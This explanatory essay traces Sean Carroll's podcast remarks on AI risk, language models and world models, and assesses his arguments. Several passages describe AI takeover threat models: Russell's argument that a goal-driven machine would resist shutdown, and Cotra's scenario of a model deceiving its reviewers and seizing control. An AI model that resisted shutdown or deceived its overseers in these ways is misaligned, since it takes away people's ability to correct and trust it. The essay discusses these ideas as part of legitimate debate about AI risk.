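# Sean Carroll on AI risk in the Mindscape Ask Me Anything episodes, 2020 to 2025

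## What are the Ask Me Anything episodes, and what did Carroll say about AI before ChatGPT?

Sean Carroll is an American theoretical physicist and philosopher who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and hosts *Mindscape*, a weekly interview podcast about science, philosophy and society. He also records a monthly Ask Me Anything (AMA) episode, in which he answers questions from listeners who support the show through the crowdfunding site Patreon. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of these episodes after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Carroll holds that an artificial system could in principle be conscious, but has argued that the systems behind ChatGPT are far from human-like intelligence.

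Those systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune it to answer people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. When Carroll used the term in 2023, he also meant that the machine would have human-like tendencies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

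Carroll comes to AI from outside the field. In *Transcript for Sean Carroll*, the podcaster Lex Fridman introduced him as a specialist in quantum mechanics, gravity and cosmology at Caltech, where he worked before moving to Johns Hopkins in 2022. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 *Mindscape* interview, Carroll called himself "not really an AI person." He does have a settled view of minds, physicalism, which holds that everything, minds included, is physical. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2022) for November, he said he believed the world to be "fundamentally physical," with evolution and culture, like tables and chairs, as real higher-level features of it. A physicalist can doubt that a given machine thinks, but the doubt has to be based on how the machine works, not on its lacking a soul.

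### How the episodes work

Carroll was already recording AMAs for his supporters when he began releasing them to everyone in November 2020. He explained the arrangement in Mindscape's *AMA* (2020) for that month. Only supporters, who then gave a dollar or two per episode, could still ask questions, and they heard each AMA a week or two early. The public got it in the middle of the month, with a list of the questions and a transcript. The public record therefore doesn't include anything he told supporters about AI before November 2020.

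In 2020 Carroll said he tried to answer every question. By August 2021 he was choosing which to answer, and he wrote in that month's notes to Mindscape's *AMA* (2021) that the choice depended mainly on whether he had "anything interesting to say." Each supporter may also mark one question in a lifetime as a priority, and Carroll promises to do his best to answer it. In Mindscape's *AMA December 2022* (2022) he apologized for leaving many questions out and said he records eleven AMAs a year, skipping January.

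Carroll answers aloud and without a script. He corrects himself mid-sentence, admits that he has only just thought of something, and sometimes gives up on a question. Listeners cannot follow up. The AMAs are therefore good evidence of what he was inclined to say on a given date about a subject someone else had raised, but weaker evidence of his considered position. The number of AI questions is also a poor guide to how much he thought about the subject, because people who pay to question a physicist mostly ask about black holes and quantum mechanics, and he then drops questions he has little to say about. The transcripts need some care because they contain errors, such as "shortages capped" for "Schrödinger's cat" in the one for November 2022.

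### AI among the things that kept him awake

Carroll mentioned AI as a danger in the first public AMA. Fred Alexander had noticed that Carroll often said something was not among the ten things that kept him up at night, and asked what was. Carroll began with the state of democracy, in the United States and elsewhere, and then climate change. He next named a group of technologies whose rapid progress could "shake things up": genetic engineering, artificial intelligence, brain-computer interfaces, and biological weapons, along with natural or engineered pandemics. He dwelt on nuclear war, saying that thousands of weapons stood ready to fire and that every day it became easier for someone other than a relatively responsible government to build one. He thought the problem behind all of these was that technology had given humanity enormous leverage long before it gave people the wisdom to handle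 it.

AI was on Carroll's list in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, but it is harder to tell how much weight he gave it. In his answer, he didn't say how AI would do harm or how likely that was, and he didn't distinguish between a machine that escapes human control and one that people misuse.

Carroll had heard the case for worrying about loss of control, though. Earlier that year he had spent more than an hour interviewing one of its best-known advocates, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell argues that engineers build AI systems to be good at achieving objectives and then give them objectives, but people are bad at stating objectives completely. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Russell said that if we told a very capable machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial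 level, the simplest plan would be to get rid of the people who emit it. If we forbade it to kill anyone, it might spend decades persuading people on social media not to have children.

Russell argued that people could not easily solve the problem by switching the machine off. A system with a fixed objective will foresee that someone may try and will act to prevent it, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. Russell stressed that this behavior follows from having a goal and requires no survival instinct. He proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people shut it down, because their wish to do so is evidence of what they want. Russell's group had tried the idea in very small simulated worlds.

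Carroll accepted much of this. In his introduction he put the problem his own way, saying that programming is hard because it is hard to state what one wants. When Russell argued that nothing in intelligence itself makes a machine care about humans, any more than about Antarctic krill, Carroll said he was "completely on your side." He also said he liked the idea of building in uncertainty about human wishes, but he asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from editing its own motives.

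Carroll pressed Russell hardest on how the harm would physically come about. He asked whether listeners should picture a program someone writes, something that emerges from the internet, or a robot. Russell thought a system drawing on much of the world's cloud computing was more likely than a single robot, and pointed out that Hitler had changed the world mainly with words. Carroll asked for more detail, such as whether the machine would misdirect the food supply or make a million subtle interventions on social media. Russell answered that he could describe scenarios, but people would propose a rule against any one he described, and a different one would happen instead.

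Both sides of that exchange have some merit. Russell's point also applies to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. A person can be sure of losing to it without being able to say which move will beat them. But AlphaGo's record of wins justifies that confidence. When nobody has built the machine in question, a skeptic has little to examine unless someone commits to a scenario.

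The two men also meant different things by superintelligence. Russell offered the fossil fuel industry as a familiar example of an algorithm that pursues its objective, profit, while wrecking what that objective leaves out. Carroll replied that the industry is not superintelligent, because it has no self-awareness and is merely doing its job. He took the word to suggest something more human-like, which "knows what it's doing and wants to do it." Russell's argument depends only on a system being very good at getting results. Someone who thinks danger requires self-awareness will therefore be less alarmed by a system that is merely competent. Carroll was interviewing Russell and may have pressed points he did not hold, so the exchange is better evidence of how he framed the matter than of what he believed.

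Russell told Carroll that he expected human-level AI nearer the end of the century, later than most researchers did, and that he thought about half a dozen major breakthroughs were still to come. He said that a system trained to take Japanese university entrance exams picked up statistical patterns in the wording without understanding any of the questions. Carroll brought up an earlier guest, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had argued that AI lacked common sense. Carroll therefore came away from 2020 with a case for preparing early for a distant problem.

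### Could a machine be conscious?

Carroll said more about machine consciousness in the November 2020 AMA. A supporter named Jonny asked whether he would move his consciousness into an android to extend his life indefinitely, assuming the procedure worked and left his thoughts and feelings intact. Carroll hesitated. He had "quite high credence" that people could build conscious androids or conscious AI (credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim), and he saw no need for neurons or "wet biology." But he doubted that the android would be him. He thought it might be some extension of his present self into something different.

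He then borrowed an idea from the philosopher L. A. Paul, a former guest. Some choices change the person who makes them, and it is unclear whether the preferences they had before or after the change should count. Most people would not want to become a vampire, for example, but a vampire is glad to be one. Carroll concluded that he had no idea whether life as an android would be worth having. His physicalism allows for a conscious machine but leaves open which machine, if any, would be the same person as a given human being.

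Gregory Kusnick took the question further in the same episode. He imagined a computer made of enzymes that records each step of its calculation as a new layer on a growing protein crystal. If it simulated human history in detail, the finished crystal would contain everything that happened in the simulated world. Kusnick asked whether the simulated people still have experiences while the crystal sits on a shelf. Carroll said that everything it means to be conscious depends on a system changing over time, which seems to count against the crystal. Yet many physicists who work on quantum gravity suspect that time itself emerges from something timeless, and if that is enough for human experience, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for the crystal. His tentative answer was that the experiences might be real within the crystal's own emergent time but inaccessible from ours. He added that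 he had not thought about it very deeply.

Across the two replies, Carroll's test for consciousness is what a system does over time, regardless of what it is made of. He does not say which machines would pass, and he discusses none that existed in 2020.

### Few questions about AI in 2021 and 2022

Supporters asked more about minds than about AI as a technology. In August 2021 Michael Edelman asked why consciousness should not arise in networks of people, as it does in networks of neurons. He recalled that Carroll had dismissed the idea of conscious nations as a kind of anthropomorphizing. The list for Mindscape's *AMA* (2021) in November has one question about two identical conscious robots sharing copied memories, and another about whether intelligent machines without consciousness would ever wonder, unprompted, why they were themselves. It also has two on longtermism, the view that improving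 the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of the present. In the list for Mindscape's *AMA* (2022) in April, Bruno Teixeira asked about chatbots as company for lonely people. Sherry Turkle, an earlier guest, had rejected the idea because she saw this as a job for humans, and Teixeira asked why society could not have both. In the same list, Brad Malt asked whether looming disasters might help explain why nobody has noticed advanced alien civilizations.

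The complete question lists for November 2020 and for April, November and December 2022, together with most of those for August and November 2021, include only two questions about what AI programs might do for people: Teixeira's, and one on mathematics from November 2022. No question in them is about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Supporters asked the questions, so the scarcity doesn't show what Carroll thought about AI. At eleven episodes a year, these six lists cover about a quarter of the episodes in the period, and the others could be different. Readers can check in a searchable document of questions and answers from all the transcribed AMAs, which a supporter named Siddhartha compiled and Carroll announced in Mindscape's March 2023 *AMA*.

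Carroll made his clearest pre-ChatGPT statement about AI as a tool in the Mindscape AMA released on November 7, 2022, about three weeks before the chatbot. A supporter called Thewinningticket noted that Einstein had learned the geometry he needed for general relativity from a friend, and asked whether an AI program might one day suggest suitable mathematics to a physicist writing a paper. "Sure, absolutely," Carroll said. He and his collaborators had recently needed the Radon transform, which CAT scanners use to rebuild a three-dimensional image from slices, and had to look it up. He said he would use AI as he used Wikipedia, to find a pointer to something else or a formula he could rederive himself. He would not trust the AI available then to do a calculation, but if it laid one out, he could check it. He also expected AI to change how both theoretical and experimental physicists work, in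 ways that were hard to predict.

Carroll took a modest view of the tools and was fairly open about their future. He was commenting only on their reliability and did not say that the programs failed to understand mathematics. His rule of checking the output would apply equally to a program that understood it well.

The same episode opened with a question from Johan Falk, who felt that a great deal was at stake. He named global warming, AI, growing hostility between groups and the rise of China, and asked whether this was a crucial point in history. Carroll thought it was, because things were changing very fast and people had become powerful enough to do tremendous damage to the planet. He credited the first point to recent guests, including William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes on the long-term future. His examples of the second were nuclear war, climate change and engineered pathogens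 worse than COVID-19, and he spent longest on threats to American democracy. He again used the word "leverage," as he had two years before, and added that a time a century later might well seem even more crucial. Carroll did not mention AI in his answer, although Falk had named it. He had brought it up unprompted in 2020, so the omission is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it.

The next AMA came out on December 5, 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. One supporter mentions that the soccer World Cup is in progress, so at least that question dates from late November or the first days of December. None of the questions was about AI. Two supporters asked about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Its most famous donor's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had just collapsed. Bert Rich asked about the "great filter," a hypothetical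 barrier that stops civilizations from lasting. He listed climate change, wars and pandemics as the usual candidates and proposed a physics experiment gone wrong. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2023) for February, after Carroll's winter break, a supporter already called the question about ChatGPT "obligatory" and had asked the chatbot to answer it in Carroll's name.

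## Why did Carroll think language models were far from human-like intelligence?

A supporter using the name Peewee Munster asked ChatGPT three questions, telling it each time to answer as Sean M. Carroll, and Carroll read out the replies at the start of Mindscape's February 2023 AMA. Asked what he thought of ChatGPT, the simulated Carroll called it fascinating but recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism," an answer Carroll found typically wishy-washy. Asked how he met his wife, it said that they were physics graduate students together at the University of Chicago. Carroll had been a professor there, never a student, and his wife had no connection with Chicago and never did graduate work in physics. It also gave his favorite pizza as a Margherita, though his actual favorite would involve pepperoni.

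Carroll noticed that the pizza answer stuck to Margherita throughout, so it wasn't a random collection of words. But he thought the errors showed how the program works. When people talk about a spouse, he said, they have a concept that comes with other knowledge, such as that people generally have one spouse, not twenty, and never a negative number. In his view ChatGPT has nothing like this. It has patterns of words and sentence structures that tend to appear near one another, such as "physics" and "Chicago" near his name. He saw "a vast gulf" between that and having a world model, an internal representation that corresponds to how things are and that the system can use to reason.

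The answers show that ChatGPT would state falsehoods fluently, but they are weaker evidence that it lacked concepts, because someone can know what a spouse is and still be wrong about Carroll's. The prompt had told it to play a man when it had little information about his private life, and a human actor in that position would also make things up. The invented courtship even fits the concept that Carroll said was missing, since it has one wife, a plausible place to meet her, and a friendship before the dating.

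Carroll concluded that such systems were "nowhere close to true artificial general intelligence" and clearly not conscious, even though they could probably pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person that it is human. He also called them extremely important. Later, a supporter called LiameYmton asked whether the current wave of AI research had an obvious ceiling or was a defining moment for the species. Carroll didn't know whether it was a defining moment. He presumed there was a ceiling somewhere, but he did not predict that progress was about to stall. He said real progress is uneven, with slow poking around and then a leap. He thought researchers might end up with something very different from the intelligence they had set out to build, and that it could matter a great deal anyway.

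### What he heard from Raphaël Millière

In March 2023 Carroll interviewed Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University who studies language models, in *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Millière warned against inferring that a network trained to predict the next word can do nothing else. He drew an analogy with evolution, which selects for passing on genes, though it would be odd to say that a person in conversation is only passing on genes and so isn't really thinking. Similarly, predicting words well in every kind of text might require sophisticated abilities. Carroll agreed that a system could be intelligent and "still just be predicting the next word."

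Millière also divided the understanding of words into the ability to connect a word to things in the world, as when someone picks out a eucalyptus in a forest, and the ability to connect words to each other, as in definitions and inferences. An expert who has read everything about eucalyptus trees but never seen one has plenty of the second ability and little of the first. Millière thought a language model could get some of the second from text alone. Carroll counted this as "a kind of understanding." He said that people with experience of the world wrote most of the text, so it would be weird if a model could infer nothing about the world from it.

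The interview prompted several questions in Mindscape's April AMA (2023). Jesse Rimler asked how artificial networks could teach us about the human mind if they do not work like brains, since nobody studies airplanes to learn how birds fly. Carroll replied that findings about networks might not apply to the brain but could suggest ideas about it that nobody had thought of. He told another supporter, James Swift, that networks have a practical advantage because researchers may open one up and look at its neurons, which ethics boards will not let them do to a person.

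Jeffrey Segall suspected that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, already had about as many connections as the brain has synapses, and asked about machine rights. Carroll did not think the two numbers were very directly comparable. He said GPT-4 was not close to being a general intelligence or an agent. It asserted falsehoods very confidently, it could not yet extrapolate and create as people do, and it did not get bored or annoyed when nobody talked to it. Yet he had no criterion for granting rights. He said the models' tricks were not up to the task but added, "maybe we're close."

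Only some of these reasons concern limits on what a system can do. Confident errors and weak extrapolation are such limits, and better engineering might remove them. A system that never gets bored is unlike a living thing, but it could still outperform people at every task. When Jason Ricciardi asked about programmers' jobs, Carroll discussed only what the systems could do. He had been using an AI extension to write small Python programs and found it "absolutely game-changing" for people who write software for a living. He expected the work to change a great deal without reducing the need for developers, because someone would still have to pose the problem and check the result.

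### The November 2023 solo episode

In the October 2023 AMA, Johan Falk asked why AI experts disagree so radically about the risks. The question helped prompt a solo episode, "AI Thinks Different," in which Carroll (2023) gave his fullest account. He recorded it days after OpenAI's board fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rumors were circulating that a new OpenAI system called Q-Star was close to AGI, which Carroll thought "hilariously unlikely." He had considered writing an academic paper on the subject but decided that other people knew the previous work better. He invited listeners to correct him.

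Carroll, a physicalist, said several times that nothing in principle prevents a computer from duplicating human reasoning. Whether a particular program has done so depends on its internal workings and how they developed, and he thought LLMs differed from people in both. He said his disagreement with people who expected AGI soon was more about general intelligence, the "GI," than about AI.

Carroll's first claim was that LLMs do not model the world, though they often answer as if they did. GPT correctly answers, for example, that a cup on a book on a table is more stable than a table on a book on a cup. Carroll considered this weak evidence of a world model, because the training text covers so much that a system could get such answers right by stringing familiar words together. He therefore looked for questions in which the familiar words would lead to a wrong answer.

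Carroll began with Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle. A woman is put to sleep and a coin is tossed. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, in which case her memory of the first waking is erased. On waking, should she think the chance of heads is a half or a third? When Carroll described the setup without naming it, ChatGPT recognized the puzzle at once and reported both answers. He then disguised it more heavily, with three wakings instead of two, some irrelevant quantum mechanics and transporter machines. ChatGPT called it a fascinating philosophical question and tried to answer, but did not recognize the puzzle. Carroll took this as "a tiny, tiny amount of evidence" that the program was following the words and missing the structure.

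He found the next example more convincing. He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast iron skillet with his bare hands if he had used it yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. ChatGPT said yes and warned of severe burns, even though the skillet had had a day to cool. Carroll's explanation was that most people who write about hot skillets say not to touch them, and the single word "yesterday" was not enough to outweigh that.

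He put the remaining questions to GPT-4. One was whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers grow. GPT-4's answer was that a prime product is very unlikely and becomes even less likely with larger numbers. Carroll replied that the chance never changes, because a product of two whole numbers greater than one is never prime. He admitted that he should have excluded zero and one, but the omission matters more than he allowed. If 1 is included, the chance does fall. Of the 100 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, 8 have a prime product, each of them 1 times a prime, while only 50 of the 10,000 pairs from 1 to 100 do. GPT-4's response also contained a contradiction, which is better evidence for Carroll's view than the claim he criticized. It correctly stated that two integers greater than one cannot have a prime product, then concluded that their product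 is "almost always" composite.

His favorite test was chess on a torus, a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece can leave one side and reappear on the other. He asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win. It discussed first-move advantage, altered strategy and the lack of data, and suggested that White might keep some edge. Carroll called this highly sophisticated nonsense, because the back rows are now adjacent and White's king can capture Black's on the first move. Some readers of his episode page disputed that answer. One argued that White starts in check from three pieces with no legal way out, so Black wins. Another said the position is illegal because both kings are in check. Under all three answers there is no real game to play, and GPT-4 missed that. But the disagreement also shows that a person who can picture the board may still get the answer wrong.

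He also drew a contrast with AlphaGo, which he said merely runs through a billion combinations with no overall feeling for which side is ahead. This was a mistake, because besides searching through moves, AlphaGo has a neural network trained to judge from a position which side is likely to win.

Carroll's second claim was that LLMs have no feelings or motivations. He drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a former podcast guest, who argues that feelings help a body keep itself in working order. An organism feels hunger, pain, boredom or anxiety when something needs fixing, and these feelings evolved because organisms that kept themselves alive left descendants. Carroll said that students would become annoyed or worried if he stood silently in front of a class, but ChatGPT does nothing if he opens it and types nothing. Programming it to complain after a few minutes would, he said, give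 it only "fake motivation." He acknowledged that people could put AIs in robot bodies, let them compete and let the failures die, but said that nobody was building LLMs this way.

One reader objected that evolution produced human goals as a by-product of selecting for something else, so training might also give an LLM goals of its own, such as sounding smart. Millière had been skeptical in March that LLMs had such goals, because they learned passively and their internal numbers stayed fixed after training. But he added that a full answer would require defining a goal and looking for one inside the network. Carroll's argument shows that LLMs lack the biological source of human goals, but it doesn't rule out other sources.

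Carroll's third claim was that words like "intelligence" and "values" got their meanings from human beings, so people who apply them to LLMs bring along associations that may not fit. Physicists have the same problem with "entanglement," which makes people imagine a string between two particles. In a standard thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips. Carroll denied that this machine has a value. "Values are not instructions you can't help but follow," he said. He thinks people construct morality by making their existing feelings and inclinations more systematic, and that an LLM has none to start from. He therefore wanted researchers to talk about "AI safety" instead of "value alignment," though he agreed that the work matters.

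Carroll also asked GPT whether it had values, and the reply was no. He agreed but suspected that its makers had trained it to respond that way. He was right to be cautious, because if a fluent claim to have values is "zero evidence" of having them, as he argued, a fluent denial isn't evidence of lacking them.

His last claim was that imitating people had turned out to be surprisingly easy. Ten years earlier, he said, many people assumed that AI would not sound human until someone reproduced the brain's complicated mechanisms, but LLMs managed to sound human without them. He offered two explanations. Perhaps people are simpler than they suppose, and a long enough list of responses would capture most of what they say. Or people may be complex but mostly run on autopilot, using their full abilities only on special occasions. He leaned toward the second, which would explain why it is hard, but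 possible, to find questions that expose an LLM. He left out a third possibility, that learning to imitate people had given the networks some of the abilities behind human speech. Leaving it out depended on his earlier conclusion that they have no world model.

### Would a world model be surprising?

Carroll said his tests were not definitive. His main argument was that developers train an LLM to produce plausible sentences and never train it to represent the world. He thought it would be "remarkable" if an LLM had nonetheless come to model the world as the best way to produce those sentences, and he saw no reason to think this had happened.

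But we can't infer from a training goal which methods a model will learn to achieve it. Millière had noted that a model of a few gigabytes may learn from terabytes of text, so it cannot store all that text. It has to find regularities in the text, many of which exist because of regularities in the world. For example, keeping track of the board would help someone predict the next move in thousands of game records. Carroll had also just admitted that training on text produced far more than he would have expected, which should have made him less confident in his judgment of what else it could produce.

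A better test is to look inside a network, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did with a small model called Othello-GPT. *Does AI Understand the World*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls their work a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models. The team trained a GPT-style network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They needed this last step because, as Millière had explained to Carroll, finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Othello is a very simple world with exact rules, but the network built a model of the board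 even though its only task was to predict the next move. Li's team had published the result about a year before Carroll's episode.

Evidence from a full-sized language model came later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin." When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento." The model was combining two facts about the world through an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

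Carroll might reply that he meant something else by a world model. He had described one as a set of statements, such as "gravity attracts," found in "special knowledge centers" inside the program. That description fits older AI systems, in which programmers wrote the knowledge down explicitly, but neural networks spread it across many units. In a later Mindscape AMA, Malte Ubl was surprised that the solo episode had never mentioned emergence, one of Carroll's favorite subjects, and asked whether a world model could emerge in existing systems. This is a strong objection given Carroll's own account of emergence. In April he had told Mindscape listeners that a table is a real, higher-level way of describing many atoms, though no atom is a table. Similarly, "it has a model of the board" could be a true description of a network in which no single part contains the board.

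### Capability and human likeness

In making his first claim, Carroll sometimes said that LLMs do not model the world the way people do, and at other times that they do not model it at all. The experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude are strong evidence against the stronger version but are consistent with the weaker one. Lindsey's team also found evidence for the weaker version. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude got the right answer by an unfamiliar method, estimating the rough size of the sum along one path while finding its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, Claude instead described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

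Other writers treat the two questions separately. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who try to refute the argument that LLMs do not represent the world, distinguish a model's internal representations from its dispositions to act. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, quotes the writer James Somers, who doubts that ChatGPT has any inner life but finds that it "seems to know what it's talking about." On this view, a system could understand a great deal and still have no feelings. Carroll has good reason to say that LLMs lack hunger, boredom and an evolutionary history, but we can infer little from those differences about which problems an LLM can solve.

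Carroll's definition of AGI connected the two questions because it required human-like tendencies as well as abilities. In the solo episode he said that nothing without the crucial features of living organisms could count as a general intelligence. By that standard, an LLM could match people at every intellectual task and still not qualify as AGI. Someone who uses AGI to mean only broad ability could accept everything Carroll said about feelings and still expect AGI soon.

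In his one forecast about ability, Carroll said that learning patterns from everything people have already written has built-in limitations, so LLMs might not develop the insight that cutting-edge science needs or make art that is new in the way human art can be. He immediately added, "Or maybe they do, I don't know."

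## How seriously did Carroll take the risk of human extinction?

Carroll wanted people to be cautious about AI, but he gave little weight to estimates of the chance that it would wipe out humanity. He explained why in Mindscape's *AMA May 2023*, when Johan Falk asked how people should treat the risk of AGI overrunning humanity within about 50 years. Falk noted that a fair number of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent risk of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," and felt this put him in a situation like Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging.

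The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, takes such reasoning to an extreme. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people in another universe by magic unless you hand over $10. You think there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real. The expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability: 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 deaths. Paying $10 to prevent that looks like a bargain, and if you become more skeptical, the stranger can simply threaten more people.

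A 10 percent risk of extinction would be a much more ordinary reason to act. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and people insure their houses against far less likely losses. Falk's case resembles the mugging only if the 10 percent has no better basis than the stranger's threat.

### A number or a path

Carroll didn't take the researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction "very seriously at all." He told Falk that being an expert in AI is very different from being an expert in human extinction, which might take knowledge of biology, sociology, economics and ecology. He also wasn't sure that all these researchers were experts in AI. He said some self-proclaimed experts had never written a routine for backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network during training.

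Carroll still thought there was reason for care. With climate change, people know roughly what is happening and that it is bad, but with AI "we should recognize the unknown." He said people were doing something radically new, so they should move slowly, check their work and try to think of all the specific ways it could go wrong. He didn't think a bare figure of 10 percent helped them do that. "Where did that number come from? How do you calculate that?" he asked. He would be much more interested in a specific series of events that ends in terrible consequences, because people can try to prevent it.

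Carroll was just as reluctant to put a number on machine consciousness when David Mieluk asked about it in the same episode. He said it was harder to know what the claim means than to choose a probability such as 75 percent. He suspected that consciousness has several aspects and that some might appear in machines before others. But he had a very high credence that machines could in principle do essentially anything a human can do, so his doubts about extinction estimates didn't come from thinking that human-level machines are impossible.

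Carroll's answer to Falk covered only extinction, not disempowerment. Earlier in the episode, Mike Brock had worried that the internet, AI and complex social systems were taking society out of human control, and Carroll said he completely shared these concerns. He talked about institutions so large that ordinary people have little say in them, and about the damage this does to democracy. He didn't connect the two answers, though a permanent loss of control over such institutions would be a form of disempowerment even if nobody died.

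### Where the 10 percent came from

Falk's wording closely follows a question in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about 740 of them, roughly one in six, replied. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

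Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same survey supports Carroll's suspicion of such numbers. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two milestones are very similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. These surveys show that serious worry is common among researchers, but they don't measure the risk itself.

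However, Carroll's remark about backpropagation doesn't fit the best-known people who worry about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make the method standard in the 1980s, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month, some 300 AI experts, according to Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. They wanted the world to treat the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement didn't include a probability or describe how AI might cause extinction.

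The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already published both. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
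| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The calculation answers Carroll's question about how anyone arrives at such a number, but the inputs are still judgments. Halving the third, fourth and fifth probabilities lowers the total to about 0.6 percent. The calculation is useful mainly because a skeptic can say which probability seems too high and why.

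### Tiny chances on both sides

Carroll supported his answer to Falk with a point he had heard from Martin Rees, a British astronomer and earlier podcast guest. As Carroll recalled it, Rees told a parliamentary committee that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had a non-zero risk of causing a disaster as bad as the end of the Earth. It also had some chance of revealing a source of free energy and leaving humanity "awash in abundance." Both chances were extremely small, but one could be a million times larger than the other, and nobody knew which. Carroll concluded that people should be careful instead of pretending to calculate.

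In his November 2023 solo episode, Carroll applied similar reasoning to AI. He said there is always a tiny chance that AI will destroy humanity, but also a tiny chance that it will save humanity from biological warfare, nuclear war or climate change. He added that these other threats might be much more likely, and that help from AI might be the best hope of surviving them.

This is a good answer to Pascal's mugger. For all you know, paying the stranger might provoke some other being to kill a quadrillion people, and you have no reason to think one fantasy more likely than the other. It works less well against Falk, whose question was about a 10 percent risk. Carroll's comparison assumes that the risk from AI is tiny, which is what the two sides disagree about. Physicists had evidence that the risk from the collider was tiny, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies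 at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable evidence that machines more capable than people are safe.

Delaying a useful AI system by five years would deprive people of five years of its benefits, but extinction would be permanent. That is an argument for delay, unless another disaster that AI could have prevented happens in the meantime.

Uncertainty can also be a reason for more precaution. Suppose someone can't decide whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent and gives the two figures equal weight. The average is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the higher figure. Lowering that average requires evidence against the higher figure, and "nobody knows" doesn't provide any. Carroll could fairly reply that the equal weights are made up too.

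Yet elsewhere in Mindscape's May episode, he rejected the idea that uncertainty about the climate was a reason not to move quickly, and he said people should "very, very much worry about" even a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. He had some reason to treat AI differently, since scientists can measure warming and nuclear weapons already exist. That difference justifies less confidence about the size of the AI risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

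Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has collaborated with Carroll and was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, reached a similar position but accepted the use of numbers. In *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023), he put the probability at about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Carroll denied that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has values at all, whereas Aaronson found it hard to believe that such a machine could master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal.

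### Scenarios that describe a path

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had published a detailed account of how AI could lead to disaster. In her scenario, a company trains one model to do many kinds of computer work and rewards it when human reviewers approve of the results. The reviewers make mistakes, so the model gets more reward by sometimes deceiving them than by always being honest. The company then uses many copies of the model for research, including AI research, and progress soon becomes too fast for people to follow. The surest way for the copies to keep their rewards high is then to take control from the people who could correct them.

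This is the sort of account Carroll had asked for, and it suggests places to intervene, such as better reviewing, tests for deception and limits on deployment. But it depends on the model coming to pursue goals of its own, and Carroll held that LLMs have no motivations. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) includes a slower path that is closer to the fears Carroll shared with Brock. In it, institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as profit or reported crime, until people can no longer steer them.

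Carroll was right that a specific path to disaster is more useful than a number to someone trying to prevent it. But as Stuart Russell had warned him in 2020, ruling out one scenario leaves others. The lack of a convincing scenario is therefore weak evidence that the danger is low.

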